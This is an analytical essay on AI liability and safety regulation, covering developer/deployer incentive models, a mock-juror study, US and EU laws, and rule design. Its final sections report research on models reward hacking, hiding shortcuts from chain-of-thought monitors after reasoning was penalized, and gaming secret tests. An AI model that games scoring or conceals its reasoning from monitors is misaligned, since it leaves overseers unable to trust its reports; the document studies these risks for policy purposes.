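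At first, only the firms pay for accidents. Each firm trains its chatbot until another example would cost more than it saves, so it does less training if the developer has already done more. If a firm wants the equivalent of 500 examples and the developer has supplied 100, the firm adds 400. If the developer had supplied 200, the firm would add 300, and the chatbot would be no safer. But the firm would save money, so the developer could charge it a higher fee.

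But the fee gives the developer only part of the saving. Suppose another $1 million of safety work by the developer would save each of five firms $300,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the developer can negotiate a fee of only half of each firm's saving, it would collect $750,000, which is less than the work costs, so it doesn't do the work. The firms would be better off paying $250,000 each to get it done, but they negotiate separately, after the developer has decided how much to invest. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

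Competition, by contrast, pushes the firms to make their chatbots safer, because a firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. As a result, firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, though this may still be less than customers who get bad advice would want.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms or the developer never lowers safety. Tsoy says this result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they simplify costs and don't model competition and bargaining directly.

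The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a developer that does less makes the product less safe unless a rule forces the specialist to do more. In Tsoy's model, the firms aim for a fixed total, so they already make up for a developer that does less, even without a rule. A required minimum below that total gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. A higher minimum forces the firms to train more, and the developer does at least as much as before.

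The practical question is therefore how deployers respond when a developer gives them a less safe model. A bank with its own engineers might add filters until the chatbot meets its usual standard. A small firm might run the same short checklist on every model it buys, making it closer to the specialist that Laufer and colleagues describe. Neither paper tests its assumption against data on what companies do.

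Tsoy's result doesn't mean that stricter rules are always better. Firms may stop using the model if compliance costs too much, and the developer may leave the market.

### Making the developer liable

Tsoy also considers what happens if the developer has to pay for accidents at its customers' firms. Before the change, the total amount of safety training rises and falls with

(1 − a − w) × b.

The 1 is the most that any customer would pay for a unit of a firm's product, and w is the developer's computing cost per unit. The first factor is therefore roughly the room for profit, while b measures the accident costs that training can reduce. New liability for the developer turns this into

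(1 − a − a′ − w) × (b + b′),

where b′ is the part of the developer's liability that more training would reduce and a′ is the part it would have to pay regardless.

Suppose the new liability raises avoidable accident costs by 10%. If the room for profit stayed the same, the product of the two would also rise by 10%, and the companies would do more safety training. But if the unavoidable part of the liability cut the room for profit by 10%, the product would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what it was, and the companies would do slightly less training than before. Liability therefore works best when a safer model would avoid most of the payments.

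In the earlier example, $10 million of baseless claims left a company's safety spending unchanged because the amount was fixed. In Tsoy's model, the unavoidable payments instead grow with sales, so each sale is less profitable and the firms sell less. A given safety improvement then prevents fewer accidents, so it is worth spending less on safety.

Moving existing accident costs from one company to another doesn't change either company's reason to invest in safety. Suppose a travel agency pays the developer $400,000 a year and expects another $100,000 in accident costs. If a new law makes the developer responsible for $60,000 of those costs, the developer can raise its fee to $460,000. Both companies then expect the same profit as before.

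But this depends on the developer and each firm negotiating over the firm's safety training as well as the fee, as they do in this part of the model. A developer with thousands of small customers on standard terms can't negotiate with each one, and it may charge careful and careless customers the same price. Customers would then have little reason to be careful if the developer pays for their accidents.

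The customer also has to be able to pay. If the customer is a startup with $1 million and it alone is liable for $10 million of harm, most of the damages will go unpaid. Making the developer liable would add a cost that neither company had expected to bear. The developer could no longer simply offset that cost by charging a higher fee, so it would have a new reason to make its model safer or choose its customers more carefully.

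Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. His formula suits frequent, fairly small errors that decline predictably with more training, not a single disaster that bankrupts everyone in the supply chain. He also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful, so his analysis can't show whether liability would cause over-refusal.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Both papers assume that companies know what each will have to pay. In an American negligence case, a jury often decides this by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. The jury can't assign any fault to the AI system, which isn't a legal person and has no money.

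Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with blame they would like to put on the machine. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four short cases:

- Scammers clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fake her kidnapping.
- Someone passes an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems.
- An editor gives an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which reveals it.
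- An AI system deletes files from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants blamed it in 37% to 40% of answers about the manuscript and the deleted files, and less often in the other two cases.

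The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't bear fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10% to the author of the manuscript, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, and then assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the author had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her share of the fault, that change would cost her $15,000. The deployer's share fell even though the AI that could no longer be assigned fault was the deployer's own system.

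Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the answers that passed the check. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it moving to the deployer. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

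These percentages cover only people who had blamed the AI. The 26 answers are about 7% of all the answers that passed the check, so this would affect a minority of jurors. The experiment had no comparison group that answered the same question twice, and some people might have changed their minds anyway. The researchers wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the deployer didn't cause the harm, which makes it more reasonable to shift blame to the user in those cases. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and discuss the case together.

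A final stage tested whether jurors change the percentages of fault they assign once they know how those percentages affect compensation. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the responsible defendants. Other rules deny compensation to a victim who was at all at fault, or at least half at fault. After learning about a rule of this kind, participants moved a percentage across the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 answers. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave the same explanation as before.

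Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could adopt joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. This rule would help victims when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. It might be simpler to treat the AI like an employee, whose share of fault the employer must take on. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

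Participants in the experiment didn't have to divide fault between a deployer and a separate developer. Nguyen and colleagues expect such companies to settle that division in their contracts. That is plausible for Microsoft and OpenAI, but less so for a small tenant-screening firm that has to accept a developer's standard terms.

### Current laws and proposals

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, divides fault between developers and deployers. It applies when the technology materially influences an important decision about someone and that person sues under the state's antidiscrimination law. According to Nguyen and colleagues, each company's share of the fault is proportional to its contribution.

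If a screening service illegally rejected applicants because of their race, for example, a court might put 20% of the fault on the model's developer and 80% on the firm that never tested the service for bias. Splitting the fault gives both companies a reason to be careful, as Laufer and colleagues would recommend. It also gives the developer a reason to warn deployers about known weaknesses, since a deployer that ignored a warning would probably bear more of the fault. But a developer could warn about everything and leave its customers to deal with the problems.

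After dividing fault, a court still needs a rule for when one company can't pay its share. Suppose the applicants' damages are $1 million and the screening firm has only $100,000. If each company owes only its own share, the developer pays its $200,000 and the firm pays the $100,000 it has. Under joint and several liability, the developer would also have to cover the remaining $700,000. That protects the applicants and gives the developer a strong reason to check whom it sells to, but the developer may also refuse to sell to careful small firms.

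The European Union's new product liability rules make companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes the same rule for American states in a second model bill, which would treat the most powerful AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

Senator Dick Durbin's U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2937* (2025), has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. It also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which matters because a developer with enough bargaining power could otherwise use its contracts to push the cost of liability back onto deployers.

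More recent proposals focus on AI agents that act against their instructions. American law may not cover such cases, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them.

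The draft SAFE AI Act has a liability clause with a similar aim. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company hacked by someone else's AI agent is such a third party. It has no contract with the developer, so it couldn't have negotiated for a safer model or a lower price. Covering unintended actions would also avoid the need to prove intent, which many hacking laws require.

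However, the deployer may be able to prevent such an attack more easily than the developer. For example, a hospital might give its agent administrator passwords the agent doesn't need, and the agent might use them to get into a supplier's network. If the supplier can recover all its losses from the developer, the hospital has less reason to restrict the passwords. The developer could require restrictions in its contract, but it would have to check that hospitals followed them. The hacking bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would apply to the hospital only if the hospital knew what its agent would do.

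### Open-weight models

Contracts are much less useful when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see what they do or take the model back. When Senator Blackburn complained about Gemma, Google could remove the model from its own website but not from other people's machines.

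The argument that a developer will just pass on the cost of liability is weaker when the developer charges no fee that it could raise. The person who changed the model may also be anonymous or unable to pay, which makes the developer an attractive defendant even if somebody else was mostly to blame.

The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts the developer from liability when a third party has substantially altered the model. This is fair to the developer if a criminal has retrained the model to write malware. But the exception could be hard to apply if a hospital trained a model on its own records and the model then recommended a dangerous dose, because the fault might have been there from the start. The parties would need to test the original model for the same mistake. With an open-weight model they could at least do so, as long as someone had kept a copy of the original.

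A broad exception would also weaken the developer's reason to build safeguards that are difficult to remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection if users can easily undo it. Leaving dangerous technical material out of the training data may last longer, although someone with enough of that material could add it back. If any substantial change to the model ended the developer's liability, it would make no legal difference after such a change which safeguard the developer had used. If liability instead depended on whether the developer could have foreseen the change, as it does in many American courts for other products, the developer would have more reason to choose the more durable safeguard.

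If developers were fully liable for whatever people do with the models they download, many would probably stop publishing models, since they collect little of the value that researchers and small businesses get from free ones. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption would protect a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

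Tsoy's model suggests that relying on downloaded models has another drawback. Firms that switch to an open-weight model may end up with a less safe product, because they lose the safety work that a developer does for all its customers at once. Each firm then has to pay for its own safety work, and none has much reason to pay for work that would also help its competitors. The mere availability of open-weight models doesn't change how much the developer and its customers invest in safety, because it only helps the customers negotiate lower fees.

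## Rules that require or reward particular safeguards

A court that holds a developer liable sets the damages but usually leaves the developer to work out what to change. Lawmakers can be more specific by requiring a safeguard or by making liability depend on whether a company used it, as Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2023 for false statements by AI systems. Most laws on advanced models since then have been less specific, mainly requiring companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

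### Liability for skipping standard practices

Henderson and colleagues want courts to judge how a company designed its system and to ignore what the company knew or intended. The company would be liable for false speech only if the system was "not designed using standard practices intended to mitigate that risk". A company that followed recognized best practices would have a safe harbor. They describe this as a modified form of negligence.

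The woman who lost an apartment over an invented fraud conviction would have a simpler case under this rule, because she wouldn't have to argue about what the company knew. If checking accusations against court records were standard practice, the company would be liable for postponing the check. If it weren't, she would probably lose, even though the company's own tests showed that its chatbot still invented convictions.

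The result therefore depends on which practices count, and the paper suggests four. One is retrieval, since a search engine that claims to find things on the internet shouldn't answer purely from the model's own predictions. Another is human feedback during training, which the law should encourage rather than treat as a sign that the company wrote the words.

A third practice is correcting persistent errors after someone reports them. Copyright law has a similar system, in which a website removes infringing material after the owner complains. That system fits chatbots imperfectly because a chatbot writes each answer afresh, so there may be nothing to take down. A developer could instead keep a list of confirmed errors for the model to consult before it answers. But the paper cites Eugene Volokh's finding that some people have abused such systems by making up lawsuits and court judgments to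 persuade internet companies to delete true information about them. A developer would therefore need to see some evidence before accepting a correction.

The last practice is to limit what AI systems say on especially sensitive topics. The law already restricts how drug companies promote medicines and how corporate insiders promote shares. For AI, it could restrict certain answers or require a disclaimer or a particular technique, such as quoting sources directly. The comparison with drug companies is imperfect, because American courts give advertising less First Amendment protection than other speech, and a chatbot answering a medical question usually isn't selling the medicine.

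This last suggestion also fits poorly with the paper's warning that liability could lead developers to write more disclaimers instead of improving accuracy, or to stop their models from discussing people at all. If the official list of standard practices included disclaimers and topic limits, the law would reward developers for doing what the paper warns against. The list could avoid this by including only safeguards that tests had shown to reduce false statements without blocking many true ones.

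"Standard" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what most companies do or what they ought to do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned its crews about. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but Judge Learned Hand held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If courts read "standard practices" as common practices, no developer would be liable for leaving out a safeguard that its competitors had also left out, and AI companies would lose the incentive to adopt safeguards that their industry neglects.

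Henderson and colleagues offer an alternative in which an agency writes rules about technical safeguards, or certifies before release that a system's safeguards are adequate. An agency could commission its own tests and give every company the same answer in advance, whereas a court has to wait for an injury and then choose between experts hired by the two sides. But the agency would need authority from a legislature, and someone would still have to decide what the rules should measure.

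### Three ways to write a rule about false accusations

A rule can name a mechanism that companies must use, set a level of performance they must reach, or require a process they must follow. Lawyers often call these design standards, performance standards and management-based regulation. The chatbot that invented criminal convictions illustrates the differences. Its red team asked it about 1,000 real people and found 40 false convictions. After a partial fix, ten remained, or 1% of the people tested, assuming the fix caused no new errors.

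| Type of rule | What the law might require | What an inspector checks | Result for this chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Check every accusation against court records | Whether the software runs the check | Fails, because the company postponed the check |
| Performance | Make false accusations about no more than 0.5% of people tested | Errors on a secret set of questions | Fails, at about 1% |
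| Process | Test for false accusations, record the results, and fix or explain each fault | The company's records | Passes if the company wrote down its reasons |

The mechanism rule is the easiest to enforce. An inspector can send the chatbot a few hundred questions and check the logs to see whether it searched the records each time. But the inspector learns little about accuracy, because the software could find a real conviction belonging to someone else with the same name, which is how many of the false accusations arose. The company would have complied with the rule, and the landlord would still have received the same wrong answer, with an official-looking source attached.

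The performance rule addresses the harm more directly and lets engineers choose the remedy, but it takes more work to test. If the limit is a 1% error rate, a tester who asks 300 questions and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. But a chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would fail that test about 78% of the time. A test of 2,000 questions that allowed up to 12 errors would be fairer. The same chatbot would pass about 79% of the time, while one with an error rate of 1% would pass only about 4% of the time.

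Rare faults require far larger tests. To be 95% confident that a chatbot makes fewer than one false accusation per 10,000 answers, a tester would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no false accusations. At ten minutes per answer, this would take 5,000 hours. Performance rules are therefore more practical for common, checkable errors than for disasters that may happen only once.

A chatbot that refuses every question makes no false accusations, so the rule would also need a minimum standard for useful answers. It might require the chatbot to report at least 90% of well-documented convictions correctly. That would prevent a company from passing by filtering out everything unfavorable.

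Companies can also prepare for a test without improving the product. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them without changing its other answers, so the questions would have to stay secret and change often.

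A regulator can write a process rule without knowing the right safeguard or error rate. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that such rules make most sense when companies differ too much for one required technology and the regulator can't easily measure the results. There is some evidence that these rules work. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that made factories write plans for reducing pollution, though most of the states didn't require factories to carry out the plans. Toxic releases fell by nearly 30% more at these factories than at others, but the effect faded after about six years.

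Factory managers could often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so a plan may have shown them changes they wanted to make anyway. A developer gains less from discovering that its chatbot defames strangers. It could comply by writing an honest report that concludes a 1% error rate is acceptable.

For false accusations, a performance rule with a minimum for useful answers looks best of the three, because the errors are common and a tester can check them. Another rule could be better for self-harm, where there is broad agreement on at least one helpful response, or for catastrophic risks, where nobody has a reliable measure of success.

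### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, comes closest to naming safeguards. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator has to say that it isn't one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them "at least every three hours" that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

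The operator can't let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. The law leaves the rest of the method to the operator, which can choose, for example, to use a filter, train the model differently or end the conversation.

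SB 243 combines a few named mechanisms with a required process. For sexual content, it sets a standard closer to negligence, requiring "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing explicit images for minors. An inspector could check the break reminder by timing it, but a dispute over "reasonable measures" might need expert witnesses.

The safeguards the law names are also fairly modest. A chatbot could refer a teenager to a crisis line and then continue a dangerous conversation, and only the less specific duty to have a protocol would restrict this. OpenAI had introduced break reminders and crisis referrals before the law passed, so these duties probably changed its product little. They matter more for smaller operators that had done less.

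SB 243's duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows, which again raises the problem of rewarding ignorance. A company that never estimates its users' ages can more easily say it didn't know that one was 14. OpenAI, which has a system for predicting users' ages, could therefore have more duties than a competitor that doesn't. A law could avoid this by applying to users whom a reasonable operator would recognize as minors.

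People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That gives companies a reason to follow the rule even when a victim would struggle to prove the value of the harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that the chatbot had become better at noticing distress, that more users were distressed, or that the chatbot had started sending the hotline number to people who were not in distress.

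### The state frontier laws and the EU code

The laws for the most powerful models rely much more on process. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects the model from theft.

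The law doesn't specify the answers. One developer could promise to filter biological research out of its training data while another promised to screen users' questions. Each would have to follow its own plan. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in this group and a much smaller share for the largest.

Developers must also publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety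 frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws appears to require a particular filter or training method.

This makes it easier for a company to comply by promising little. A developer that writes "we will consider appropriate mitigations" has less to fear from the attorney general than one that promises to stop selling a model if it fails a specific test. But publication limits how vague a company can be, since customers, journalists and competitors can compare the plans. If most developers publish a commitment to screen for biological weapons, a plaintiff could also cite those commitments as evidence of what a reasonable company does.

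The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The code's safety chapter covers models that could pose large-scale risks. Signatories commit to identifying those risks, testing for them, deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not proceeding if a model exceeds it. They must also report serious incidents, with deadlines of two to 15 days.

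For safeguards inside the model, the code mostly gives examples, such as filtering training data, screening the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and releasing it to a limited group first. A signatory must choose measures adequate for the risk, but it doesn't have to choose any particular one of these. The code is stricter about preventing theft of the model. It lists specific security measures, such as multi-factor authentication, and a signatory that leaves one out must achieve the same objective another way.

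That formula is a useful compromise. A small company gets a list it can follow, and a company with a better idea can use that instead if it shows the protection is equivalent. The formula works well for computer security because engineers largely agree on what a stolen password lets someone do. Without a performance test for comparing them, it would be harder to decide whether a new training method protects people from defamation as well as a court-records check does.

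### Regulatory powers in the federal bills

The pending federal bills would give a regulator more power than any of the state laws does. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was mostly about process. It covered model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's later revision of the bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include one Republican. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

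| Bill | Who would test the models | How it would control them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block release |

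The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this oversight power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

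These powers would give regulators a lot of influence over design even if the statute named no safeguard. A developer whose model failed a government test would have to change something before release, and the evaluators could tell it what had gone wrong. This pressure would also come earlier than a lawsuit. But until the regulator published its standards, engineers would have to guess at them, much as they now guess what a jury would think.

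The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a different bill that comes closer to naming a mechanism. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A regulator could test this by ordering a developer to suspend a copy of its model and timing how long it took. The requirement is sensible for a model on the developer's own computers, but it would be nearly impossible to meet for an open-weight model that thousands of strangers had already downloaded.

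*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on another approach, which Senate leaders were considering in September. Their draft would create a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and a company could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier House draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A weak federal rule would do less damage under the three December bills because they leave stronger state laws in place.

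### The American airbag requirement

The United States tried several kinds of rule before airbags became standard in cars. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring "passive restraints", which protect people who don't fasten a seat belt. The rule that followed limited the force on a crash-test dummy's head, chest and legs. It didn't name the airbag, and manufacturers could decide how to meet the limits.

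The requirement's first obstacle was the crash-test dummy. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court found that the government had specified the dummy so imprecisely that the same car could pass with one dummy and fail with another. The law required objective tests, so the court made the agency delay the requirement until it had a better dummy. A test of chatbots would face a similar challenge if two graders disagreed about whether an answer was defamatory. Clinicians often disagreed with one another about ChatGPT's mental health answers.

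For a while, manufacturers could instead install a system that prevented the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose it because it was cheap. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. The safeguard worked technically but failed because it annoyed people who weren't in danger at the time, as a chatbot can when it refuses a harmless request.

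A later version of the rule allowed either airbags or seat belts that closed automatically. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use the automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Many of these belts were easy to detach, so the government concluded that the rule might do little good and canceled it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. The performance rule had let companies choose an option that passed the test but could fail to protect people in ordinary use.

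The government brought the requirement back in 1984 and phased it in, still letting manufacturers choose the mechanism. In 1991, Congress specifically required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets car safety standards, estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017.

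Airbags also killed people. To pass the main test, an airbag had to inflate with enough force to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. That force could kill a child or a small adult sitting too close, even in a minor collision. The agency attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags, most of them in older models. It allowed weaker airbags from 1997, and in 2000 it added tests with dummies representing small women, children and infants.

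The history of airbags is encouraging for supporters of rules that name particular safeguards, because airbags did far more good than harm and regulators corrected the worst mistake. But airbags took almost 30 years to go from a proposal to every new car. By 1991, people could also study how airbags performed on the road, and car crashes had not fundamentally changed since 1969. An AI regulator can't count on either advantage. It could still copy the later airbag tests by including people a typical test would miss. To test for false accusations, it would ask a model about obscure people with common names as well as politicians.

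The rule also affected lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 car argued that its design was defective because it lacked a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court threw out her case because the 1984 rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several devices, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have conflicted with that choice. A federal AI rule that gave developers a similar choice of safeguards could end some state lawsuits, even if Congress had not intended it as immunity.

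### Safeguards that stop working

A required safeguard may become useless before the government replaces it. The American Enterprise Institute report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

For example, many current models work through a problem in text before answering, and developers use other software to check that text for signs of deception or other misconduct. This check is attractive to require because it is useful and easy to inspect, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when told to. Better pretraining and some architecture changes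 improved the unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score, could increase the control, as could training on text that other models had written.

OpenAI acknowledges that both are indirect measures of whether monitoring works. But a model that needs to write less has fewer chances to reveal a problem, and a model that can control what it writes could hide the problem. If a law required only this kind of monitoring, developers could end up paying for a safeguard that had lost much of its value and have less reason to look for a new one.

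The best way to keep these rules from becoming outdated is to put the goal in the statute and the technique in an agency rule with an expiry date. If the agency had to renew each required safeguard every two years, say, an obsolete one would lapse unless somebody argued for keeping it. The EU's approach of accepting equivalent measures also helps. Simple requirements can last much longer than complicated ones, and a suicide hotline, for example, will probably still be useful after today's filters are gone.

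Process rules can become outdated too. SB 53 treats the use of a large amount of computing power in training as a sign that a model might be dangerous, but better algorithms let companies train equally capable models with less. Under the law, a state agency recommends new definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Delay is also a problem for the stronger federal proposals. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest weakness.

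### Regulators who know less than developers

Dickinson's objection that lawmakers can't learn enough to write good rules is strongest against rules that name a mechanism. Regulators have to understand a harm even to set a performance level, but to name a mechanism they also have to predict what will reduce the harm.

The earlier accident model gives a rough idea of how confident a regulator should be that a safeguard works before requiring it. For a developer that expected to pay for a quarter of the harm it caused, requiring at least $7 million of effective safety measures lowered the total cost to society from $24 million to $19.5 million. If the law instead required $7 million of filters that did nothing, the developer would still spend its usual $4 million on safety, and the total would rise to $31 million. The filter requirement is therefore worthwhile on average only if the regulator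 is at least 61% sure that the filters work.

A smaller requirement might achieve nothing even if the filters did work. If they cost $3 million, the developer could cut its other safety spending from $4 million to $1 million and be as safe as before. A weak rule can have a worse effect when two companies are in a supply chain, because the developer may do less once the law makes its customer do more. A rule for a specific safeguard does the most good when it addresses a harm that companies have little reason to prevent, such as fraud that victims can't trace.

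Regulators can learn more by requiring companies to share test results, as the frontier laws partly do, or by placing evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would. They can also try a safeguard on a small scale before imposing it on everyone. For example, an agency could ask three developers to add a court-records check for a randomly chosen half of their users, then compare the number of false accusations and blocked true answers between the two groups.

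Judges and jurors usually know even less about AI than a specialized agency does. Leaving the choice of safeguards to lawsuits therefore helps only if the threat of damages makes well-informed companies choose good ones.

### Standards that suit the largest companies

"Standard practices" will often mean the practices of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they employ many of the people who understand the subject. These companies could steer the rules toward safeguards they already have. Suppose the law required every developer to pay $2 million a year for an outside audit. That would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 20% for one earning $10 million, even if the smaller company's model was safer.

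Large companies could also keep the standard low. If they all agreed that a general disclaimer was enough, a court following the proposal by Henderson and colleagues might have no standard practice against which to find them liable. This seems the more worrying possibility for defamation, because most victims are scattered and have no organization to represent them in drafting the rules.

Thresholds deal with part of the first problem. SB 53 reserves its main duties for large companies, and Ripon Advance quotes one sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act as saying that not every developer should face the same regulation. But exempting a small company doesn't make its model safe, and a five-person startup can run a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A threshold based only on size would be a poor choice for harms that small companies can easily cause. SB 243 sensibly has no revenue threshold,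 and the measures it requires are cheap.

A legislature could guard against weak standards by keeping Hand's rule from the tugboat case, under which following common practice helps a company in court but does not decide the case. It could also give victims' lawyers, outside researchers and smaller developers seats on the body that writes the standard. Private certifiers might react faster than an agency, but they would need supervision because companies would be paying them.

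### A better score and a more dangerous model

Even a well-informed, independent regulator has to measure something, and a company may improve the measurement without reducing the danger. Google reported a clear case in October 2026. When developers train a model by scoring its work, it sometimes finds a way to earn a good score without doing the task, much as a programmer might change a test so that broken code passes. Google penalized this behavior, but in one training run the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the result as a reason not to penalize written reasoning.

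Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that didn't form part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

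To see what this would mean for a regulator, suppose the model initially took 1,000 shortcuts and the 26% rise applied to all of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

There would be more shortcuts than before, including about four times as many that the monitor couldn't see. Yet an inspector who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would report a larger one.

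A comparison run makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. In that run, the scoring system had no access to the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This was one small experiment with one kind of task, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

The same thing could happen with false accusations. Suppose the official test used software to look for words such as "convicted" and "fraud" near a person's name. A developer that trained its model to pass might end up with one that instead writes that somebody "had to leave the business after the money went missing". The score would improve, but a landlord reading that answer would still turn the person down.

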